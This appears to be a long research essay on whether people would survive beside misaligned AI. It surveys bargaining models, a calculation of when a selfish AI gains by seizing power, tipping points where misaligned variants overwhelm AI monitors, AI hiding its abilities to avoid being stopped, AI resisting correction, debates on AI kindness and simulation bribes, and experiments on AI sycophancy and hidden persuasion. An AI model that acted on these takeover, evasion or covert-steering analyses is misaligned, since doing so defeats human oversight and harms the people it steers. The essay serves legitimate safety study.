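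People can fall below their old standard of living even while the AI depends on them completely. Suppose they need a tenth of the resources to match their old welfare but only a twentieth to stay fit for work, and would get even less if they refused. An AI that bargains hard enough will offer them only a twentieth. Under the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, this gives people about 62 percent of their former welfare. In one illustrative scenario, exchange could in principle protect people until the AI's independence reached 0.67, but the AI's growing bargaining power pushes them below their old welfare at about 0.34.

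The other kind of leverage, the ability to do damage, can last after AI has stopped needing people, but it works only if the damage would be large compared with what the AI can produce. If people could destroy 20 data centres, an AI with 100 would have good reason to leave them a tenth of its resources. An AI with 100,000 would lose only 0.02 percent of them and would have little reason to share. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off without people.

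Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. The mitochondria that supply human cells with energy are descended from bacteria. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Even useful mitochondria have little independence, because most of their genes have moved into the host's nucleus. Mohseni compares this with domestication, where the weaker partner survives on the stronger one's terms.

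### Promises that a stronger party can break

The two sides might try to settle generous terms early, while people still have leverage. But an AI whose power is growing can't easily prove that it will keep its word later. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Sparta's fear of a rising Athens before the Peloponnesian War. People may decide to stop the AI while they still can, even if both sides would have gained from letting it continue.

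In an example that Mohseni calculated, stopping was a loss for both sides in 65 percent of the possible later situations if the AI didn't care about people at all, and in 86 percent if it cared about them a lot. The AI that cared gave people so much in the early deal that they had more to lose by going on. The problem disappeared only when the AI was almost perfectly aligned. The percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but they show that partial alignment won't necessarily make people more willing to take the risk.

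People would also need to know when to stop. If they planned to halt any highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one that wanted to continue would have a reason to hide its abilities. People could then learn little from an AI passing a test, and they couldn't treat cheating as proof of bad intentions.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a selfish AI would gain by seizing power. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting the AI down in each period, and it values the next period 99 percent as much as the present one, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward to it. Seizing control is worth 99, minus whatever it loses in the takeover, so it would attack unless those losses were more than about 49 periods. Saklakov argues that if the AI would be no worse off attacking, peace can't be stable, because people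 who understand this will try to shut it down first.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it had only an even chance of success, and failure meant shutdown, attacking would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperating. Peace is therefore most plausible while the AI is unsure of winning, which is the period that Salib and Goldstein's proposal covers.

A promise could hold for longer if something forced the AI to keep it. Mohseni thinks people would have to build such a device while they still had leverage, because later the AI would set the terms. The device would also have to bind a system that might eventually outthink its enforcer. The enforcer might be another AI, but then people would depend on that AI's concern for them. It might instead be a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment. Relying on law, as Hanson does, has the same weakness,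 because someone must still want to enforce the law when people no longer can.

### Which AI systems spread, and which people keep leverage

Even if most AI systems were generous, the generous ones might not last. Developers constantly copy, change and retire AI systems, and in Mohseni's model the variants that keep more resources grow faster. An aligned variant that leaves a tenth of its resources to people therefore grows more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves nothing, unless penalties take more than a tenth of the misaligned variant's resources on average. For example, monitors who catch 80 percent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of those they catch impose an average penalty of 40 percent.

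If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned and will stop reporting others. This creates a tipping point. Let x be the share of resources that aligned variants leave to people, σ the fraction of resources that a caught variant loses, and q the chance of catching it when every monitor is aligned. Misaligned variants take over once their share of the population passes

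1 − x/(σq).

With x at 0.1, σ at 0.5 and q at 0.8, the tipping point is 75 percent, and misaligned variants die out below it. If misaligned systems become better at hiding and q falls to 0.25, the tipping point drops to 20 percent. A society could therefore see misaligned variants become less common for years and then lose control of them after a modest decline in monitoring.

This result depends on AI systems spreading according to how many resources they keep. Today they spread mainly because developers choose to train them and customers choose to use them. Mohseni counts those choices as possible sanctions, such as when a developer retires a system for cheating. The model fits better once AI systems control their own resources and make their own copies, as they would in scenarios where humans survive without control.

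Leverage also belongs to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole. If ten countries can each supply the chips that an AI needs, any of them can undercut the others. The price falls until the seller is no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the AI needs chips. A country keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if all ten agree to sell together.

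In Mohseni's example, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite can stay as well off as before, even if the AI does not care about them at all, until its independence reaches 0.92. The other 95 percent already need it to care about them a great deal at 0.5. But much of this gap comes from the assumption that ordinary people bargain more weakly and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would not need the AI to care about them at 0.5 either. The firmer conclusion is that control of chips would protect everyone only if the people who controlled them chose to share the benefits.

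### Whether the AI would always want more

Mohseni concludes that once AI is fully independent and people can no longer harm it, they can keep their old welfare only if it cares about them. Let α measure this care, from 0 for an AI that cares only about its own goal to 1 for one that cares only about people. Let κ be how much of its goal the AI could achieve with all the resources, x the share that people need, and b their welfare before AI. If the AI leaves them that share, it gives up κx of its own goal and gains b of human welfare. This is worthwhile only if αb is at least (1 − α)κx, so

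α ≥ κx / (κx + b).

If x is 0.1 and b is 0.632, the value in Mohseni's formula, α must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100, and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The required care approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable. This trend matters, but the exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used for human welfare and the AI's goal.

This depends on the AI having insatiable goals, so that each extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI compared with what people could do with that unit. Mohseni tested the assumption on 16,384 combinations of conditions. Where independence, the AI's bargaining power and the harm to people from conflict were all high, the median alignment (α) that people needed was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability. If the value didn't grow, the median was 0.51 and no case required near-perfect alignment.

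Technology could also help people by reducing the resources they need. If resources became 1,000 times as productive in human hands while κ rose to 1,000, people would need only a thousandth as much, and the lower bound would stay at 0.61. Mohseni doubts that this could continue forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

Growth alone wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI's territory became 1,000 times larger, so that people needed a share 1,000 times smaller. The AI could still achieve exactly as much of its goal with that share as before, so κx would not change. Greenblatt's reader raised the same difficulty with an example about peaches and apples.

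Mohseni reports Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only goods and services would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would lose little by leaving them alone.

Mohseni largely accepts this. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI can hurt people unintentionally by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's argument is therefore strong for an AI with limited goals, but weak for one that always has a use for more resources. The outcome in the models depends heavily on which kind developers build. The models can't predict that, and neither side has shown which it will be.

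Even limited goals might not be enough if people want some control as well as comfort. Suppose people put a quarter of the weight on being able to correct the AI and the rest on what they consume. If full control would give them a 50 percent chance of changing an AI that had otherwise achieved its goal completely, the AI in Mohseni's model accepts that control only if α is at least 0.67. If the chance were only 10 percent, the threshold would be 0.29. The AI has more to lose from more effective oversight, so it must care more about people to accept it. An AI that cared less might still keep people well fed, but it would not let them correct it.

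## Whether a misaligned AI would have a reason to spare people

Once an AI neither needs nor fears people, their survival depends on whether it has some other reason to spare them. Even a weak reason might be enough. If sparing people takes at most a billionth of an AI's resources, as Christiano and Greenblatt estimate, an AI willing to use a millionth for this purpose would have at least a thousand times what it needed. Christiano thinks an AI might well be willing, while Soares and Yudkowsky think it almost certainly wouldn't be. This disagreement explains much of the difference between their predictions.

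In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. The comparison doesn't settle whether an AI would spare people, and he doesn't claim it does. He complains that people respond to it by saying superintelligences will love us as parents love their children. When he explains why they won't, people reply that the solar system is large. Whether an AI would care about people at all is a separate question, which Christiano and Soares debated at length.

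### A very small amount of kindness

Christiano calls an agent kind if it wants the weaker agents that actually exist to get what they want, and he measures its kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this. Enjoying the sight of cows isn't kindness in this sense, because a more attractive cow-shaped object would do just as well. People kill cows because they gain something by it, but Christiano thinks humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on helping whatever weak creatures happened to exist.

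As Christiano understands them, Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 percent sure that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they are at least a million times kinder than that threshold. He finds that level of confidence striking.

The human example is weak evidence because it is only one case, and it might also be biased. Someone who noticed that humans love art and concluded that AI would love it too would have picked that trait because humans have it. Christiano replies that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, whether kind or cruel, would wonder whether the AI was going to kill it. So people would have reason to ask about kindness even if they weren't kind.

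He also expects an AI to have many separate motives, which gives kindness more chances to appear. Suppose an AI has 1,000 motives and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one motive is kind is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the motives all have the same origin, so that either all or none are kind, the probability is only 0.001. The argument therefore works only if the motives are fairly independent as well as numerous.

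Yudkowsky also thinks an AI would have many motives, and for that reason expects at least one of its goals to have no limit. He and Christiano could both be right if each motive gets its own share of the resources. The AI might then take almost everything for its unlimited goal and still leave a little for people.

Christiano doubts that selection would remove such slight kindness, because an agent that gives up a trillionth of its resources is hardly less successful than one that gives up nothing. He also thinks AI in particular may be kind, because developers train it to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward it for behaviour that people like. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that people would stand out to an AI as the civilisation that created it. He could imagine the chance that it cares being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

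Others in the debate thought it should focus on the AI systems that developers are likely to build first, which will probably learn much from human language. A model trained only on internet text can imitate almost the whole range of human kindness and cruelty, and further training usually makes it more helpful. One reader objected that kind words from a language model don't show a preference for being kind, because they come from a process unlike the one that produces human behaviour. That seems a fair warning against judging a model by what it says, but it doesn't show that the model has no such preference.

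### How much depends on being human

Soares argues that kindness was only one way for our ancestors to win trust and allies, which presumably helped them have more children. An AI could earn trust without being kind, for example by building a record of honesty or by letting others inspect how it makes decisions.

Human kindness may also depend on people using much the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, which would make it unpleasant to imagine someone else's pain. An AI could predict human pain very accurately using machinery that has nothing to do with its own motives. Soares offers this as an example rather than a settled theory. He thinks many such design details could affect what a mind learns, so the same training could produce kindness in a human and something quite different in an AI.

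Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind. For instance, early humans had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of who owed what. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being kind and AI systems almost none.

Christiano thinks a long list of causes supports the opposite conclusion. If kindness had a single cause, humans might have had an unusually large amount of it. Extreme results are rarer when ten separate causes add together. A single die shows 5 or more a third of the time, but ten dice average 5 or more in fewer than 1 percent of throws. Other species would have had their own accidents, and some of those would probably have made them kinder.

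This is a good reply about aliens, but it helps with AI only if training also supplies several influences that favour kindness. Christiano thinks it does, because developers train AI systems to imitate people and also expect them to appear kind. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce something other than what developers intend, much as evolution selected people for having children and produced people who enjoy ice cream and use condoms. Christiano points out that human kindness has survived similar changes in circumstances, so it isn't clear why an AI's kindness would be more fragile.

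Soares also worries about what an AI would do once it began to examine its own motives. Suppose it cares about people only when it sees a smiling face through a camera. When it notices this inconsistency, it might extend its concern to people it can't see, or it might decide that the concern was a glitch and remove it. Small differences in how it settles such conflicts could have large effects. People can change in this way too. Someone who loves sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it may, after enough thought, come to reject the habit.

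Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the debate, suspects that the idea of kindness would not hold up under this kind of scrutiny. Most people who stopped worrying about the gods that make crops grow did so because they came to think there was nothing there to care about, not because they became more callous. An AI might similarly decide that "what humans want" is a confused idea, or that some improved version of a human deserves its concern more than actual humans do. Greenblatt replied that this seems to imply that humans, after enough thought, would also let existing people die to make room for something better. He found that implausible, at least for people who wanted to go on living.

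### Training that continues after an AI becomes intelligent

Christiano finds one argument against AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped people's motives while they were, in his word, "dumb". Our ancestors couldn't always work out when kindness would benefit them, so a general habit of being kind was a useful shortcut. If evolution had kept shaping people for long enough after they became intelligent, it would eventually have made them less kind. Developers do keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent, which could make the systems less kind in the same way.

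A company might train an AI to negotiate with suppliers and reward it for getting low prices. If the AI felt slightly sorry for a struggling farmer, it would pay a little more and get less reward. Over millions of negotiations, training would weaken this sympathy, or teach the AI to express it only when doing so lowered the price.

Christiano thinks the argument works only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. Kindness usually makes no difference when an AI is fixing software or proving a theorem, and developers often reward an AI for being considerate. But he accepts that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. The danger therefore depends partly on which tasks developers train AI systems to do. One difficulty for Christiano's view is that if a trillionth part of kindness is too small for training to remove,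 training probably can't preserve it either.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Even when helping weak creatures takes very few resources, the helper may prefer to use those resources for something similar. An AI with a slight fondness for people might therefore devote a millionth of its resources to something that only resembled them.

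An AI that wanted to help actual people would still have to decide what helping them meant. It might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget, and humanity would last until someone wished for its destruction. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that prevents this by keeping people apart, but all except the most careful then ruin their own lives with badly chosen wishes. Another AI might hold humanity to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third might value all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, because they don't expect an AI to care even this much.

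An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could still make changes to it that the AI sincerely saw as improvements. Similarly, human conservationists might save a rainforest but would be tempted to remove the insects whose larvae eat other animals alive.

Christiano replies that people don't usually help others in this way. If the creatures they are trying to help say they hate the plan, most people try something else. He adds that not wanting to die is an easy preference to understand. Soares is more concerned about creatures that agree to every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. Many teenagers, for instance, hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they could.

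Carlsmith's account of niceness in *Being nicer than Clippy* supports Christiano. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that being nicer than Clippy requires giving weight to what others want and respecting certain boundaries, not just wanting to fill the universe with something better, such as happiness. If a law-abiding family fills its garage with paperclips, a tolerant neighbour leaves the garage alone, even if the neighbour could take it and would use it better.

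An AI with this attitude would avoid most of the outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Nesov suggests that in the simplest version, it wouldn't interfere with people at all, though people left alone might still destroy themselves. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of mind would arrive at such an ethic.

The debate moved Soares somewhat towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people and alter them to suit its preferences, rather than kill them. He thought Christiano's argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. That is very low, but many of the outcomes Soares fears would leave people alive. His examples of distorted care are therefore stronger evidence that survivors might live badly than that no one would survive.

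### What present language models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and then fitted scores to the answers. If outcome x has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², and similarly for y, the chance that a model chooses x is

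P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the expression in brackets is 0, the model chooses x half the time. When it is 1, the model chooses x about 84 percent of the time.

These scores described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had more consistent preferences, and in the largest, the chance of a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop real value systems, and they found cases in which models valued themselves over humans. Adjusting one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, even in new situations, so developers may be able to change such preferences.

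A later experiment suggests that these values are less stable than they look. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on five models with 50 outcomes, but sometimes told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. The model could reason before choosing. The broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in region A as worth two in region B, a change of that size could raise the figure to about five, or reverse the preference by lowering it to about 0.8.

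The models' choices varied most on subjective questions, including those about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups. In a related test, which asked models to compare countries, the smallest model's choices differed significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons between tasks, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model most sensitive to the task, differed in 33. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are more coherent, because a model could answer very consistently within each task and still have different priorities when the task changed.

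*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) examined the behaviour of 11 models, rather than their stated preferences, in simulated struggles for survival. The models could use permitted resources, cooperate with others, or take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some behaved ethically, some were exploitative, and others changed their behaviour with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. An AI that had securely taken over the world would have plenty of resources, so this result is more worrying for a war between rival AIs, in which each might believe it had nothing to spare.

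None of these experiments measures kindness in Christiano's sense. A choice between a model's own existence and a human life shows which the model ranks higher, but not how much it would give up to save people if its own existence were safe. Most parents would save their own child before a stranger's, but would also pay a penny to save the stranger's child. A more useful test might ask models to choose between keeping humanity alive and gaining one more galaxy, across many different tasks.

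Even then, we might learn little about a far stronger system from the answers. In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky remarks that a friend who shows no wish to rule the universe has never had the chance to. Present models haven't had the chance either, so their modest behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares say that an honourable manner may control a weaker AI's actions, but they expect it to fail in a superintelligence. They cautiously compare this to an adult who no longer feels bound by a promise made at age four. Bad results are uncertain evidence too, because a model that ranks itself above people today might have quite different preferences after several more years of training.

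### Payment from outside

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else made it worthwhile. In the simplest case, which Soares accepts, aliens might buy humans or stored records of them. But in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he emphasises that people would not be the ones trading with the AI. They would probably have died long before, and their revival would depend on the aliens' compassion and competence.

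An unkind AI might still spare people if it could sell them to a kind alien civilisation. If each civilisation had an independent 5 percent chance of being kind, and the AI met 100 of them, the chance that at least one was kind would be above 99 percent. Someone could therefore expect a buyer even if they doubted that an AI would ever be kind. But the buyer would have to want humans in particular, and offer more than the AI could gain by putting the resources needed to spare them to some other use.

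A stranger proposal relies on acausal trade, in which the AI trades with a party it never meets but can reason about. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how this could work. Suppose that humanity, or a similar species, builds a well-aligned superintelligence, settles much of the universe, and then simulates many worlds in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. The simulators give the simulated AI 10 real planets if it leaves people free and commits itself never to harm them, and at most a computer to run on if it doesn't.

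An AI that takes over our world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one. If it is, sparing people gains it 10 planets. If it isn't, sparing people loses it one planet, Earth. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare people if

10p > 1 − p,

which is true when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. The AI would have to commit itself early, before it was clever enough to work out whether its world was real.

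One planet is probably too small a reward, because protecting Earth might also delay the AI's expansion. Nesov estimates that a month's delay would put about 1/36 of a galaxy out of reach. The simulators could still offer ten times that much, which is less than a ten-billionth of the 4 billion galaxies they might own, although they would have to give it to every simulated AI that behaved well.

Among other objections, Soares doesn't see why an AI would expect its simulators to reward kindness to humans, when they might equally want it to make corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that a civilisation descended from humans, or from a species like them, has an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history and to care what happens to the people in it.

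Soares also thinks that humanity's success or failure may already be almost certain. If success required winning 75 coin tosses, its probability would be about 1 in 4 × 10²². The reachable universe has about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, assuming 100 billion per galaxy, so an offer of all of them would be worth only a hundredth of a star to the AI in expectation. Matolcsi thinks our chances are much better than that. He adds that those making the offer could come from a history that separated from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was much less settled.

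A further objection is that the simulators wouldn't know which AI to imitate. The one that took over might want paperclips, gold obelisks or any of countless other things. Matolcsi replies that they don't need an exact copy, because they could simulate many different AIs and give each what it wanted, so long as none could tell whether it was in a simulation. Soares thinks the real AI could tell, at least roughly, because the simulators would have to spread their efforts over a vast number of possible AIs, making any particular one far more likely to exist in reality than in a simulation. Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could judge this better than an advanced civilisation trying to fool it. Neither has a way to test this, and it may be the hardest part of the proposal to assess.

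A successful humanity also might not spend resources on saving others from extinction. Soares suspects it would get more value from spending them on its own future. Matolcsi thinks at least some people would spend resources on saving others, and intends to be one of them. One commenter guessed that this kind of insurance would have a 30 percent chance of saving people to a substantial extent if they had no easier way to survive.

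The reward would also affect how the survivors lived. Matolcsi would give an AI 10 planets for leaving people free on Earth, fewer if it killed many of them while taking over, and perhaps 10 more for improvements that people didn't object to. It would get two planets for leaving only a small free population alive, or for killing everyone but running conscious digital copies of them. An AI that found copies much easier to maintain than a living planet might choose the smaller reward.

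## What studies show about AI systems steering people

People who survive without control might keep their formal powers while AI steers how they use them, like the minister whose options an AI system writes. No study has observed a misaligned AI steering a society for its own ends. Researchers have instead looked for conversations in which people rely on an AI's judgement in place of their own, and run experiments in which they told AI systems to persuade people.

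### People who hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked on it with two colleagues at Anthropic.

Under one study's definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. Losing a skill is not enough by itself, so someone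 who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars has not been disempowered.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A user asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while an AI confirming someone's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose test with only four levels.

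Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

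The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these people ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, someone seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgements, but people may not notice these, or may never return to the chat to mention them.

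Claude seldom pushed people in a direction they hadn't already chosen. When it distorted beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing too readily, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and people usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. An AI that agrees with everyone might encourage one user to believe he is a prophet and another to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, which could make a society more confused without steering it in any one direction. The more worrying implication is that some people already follow an AI's advice so closely that an AI with its own goals could steer them.

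The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. People tend to rate unusual conversations, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, but the researchers could not tell which.

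Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They did so far less often when they seemed to have acted against their values, but still more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that trained its AI on such ratings would therefore discourage the harms that people notice and reward some that they don't. Companies often train on the scores of a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers tested one of these models on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

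The study argues for a link to society as a whole but does not measure it. Teams of people and AI may be fast enough to outcompete people working alone, even if they let AI make their value judgements. More of the important work would then express values that nobody chose. For example, a research institute that lets AI decide which policies are fair might publish ten reports in the time a more careful rival takes to publish one, so politicians would mostly read the AI's judgements. The losses could also build up in one person's life, because each decision based on a false belief affects the choices they face next.

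More recent evidence is somewhat reassuring. Stanford researchers studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted Claude's work instead of using it word for word. But in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude a task with serious consequences. Setting the direction is also only a partial safeguard, because the minister sets the direction too and still chooses among options that an AI wrote.

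### Open persuasion

AI can now change people's minds better than skilled humans can, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

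The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

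Most of the advantage seems to come from how much AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by about 4 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

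Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to. An AI trying to steer people would therefore gain little by sticking to the truth.

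The fourth experiment involved real money. People received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger, so the results show how persuasive AI can be once someone is listening, but not how often people would listen.

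### Hidden persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users could easily notice this, so covert influence by a company or an AI would have to be more subtle.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well covert persuasion by a chatbot works. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other commercial features, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary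 chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, did detect an effect from the hidden persuasion, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect, at 0.034 compared with 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary).

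One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not heard about it from the chatbot. Even after the researchers added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's screen, 40 percent of the group never heard about it. Chatbots would have even fewer chances to bring up other political subjects. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that users asked for advice on how to vote in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

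The hidden arguments also had little effect on people who did receive them. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of having at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those conversations, its size among the people who had them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark may simply be too short to convince anyone. The hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

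Even with this cautious approach, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

A determined company might do better, because it could train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions, and its users might have trusted it for years. On the other hand, the researchers picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. The experiment is good evidence that an AI couldn't quietly change a population's politics by dropping hints. But an AI that wanted power might not need to do that if it could influence particular decisions directly.

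### Choices that people ask AI to help with

An AI told to promote sponsored books influenced people's choices much more than a search engine that placed such books near the top. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used the search engine, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20 percent expected by chance. Among those who talked to the AI, 61.2 percent did.

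The researchers also instructed some of the AI systems to hide what they were doing. That made the systems less persuasive, but 40.7 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, and they scored below 10 percent on a test of identifying the promoted titles. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance did not significantly reduce the effect of promotion. Most people who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still did after the researchers explained the trick.

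The result probably differs from the one on basic income because every shopper had come to make the choice the AI was trying to influence. The AI also chose which books to describe and how, and few shoppers already had strong opinions about them. Compared with ordinary search, hidden promotion changed the outcome for about 18 shoppers in every 100.

A minister who asks an AI for five ways to cut hospital waiting times is in some respects more like the shopper than the voter. The minister may have no firm view on most of the details, and may never learn about a sixth option that the AI left out. But ministers also have officials, political opponents and journalists to challenge them, and much more depends on their choices. It is unknown whether hidden steering would work as well on them as it did on readers choosing a free book. The AI systems in the experiment, like those that argued about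 policy, were following instructions, so the results measure their ability to steer people, not their inclination to do so.

### What it would take to steer a society

People in a society consult different sources and argue with each other. AI systems could covertly steer the society only if they pushed in roughly the same direction for a long time and people had few independent sources that could correct them.

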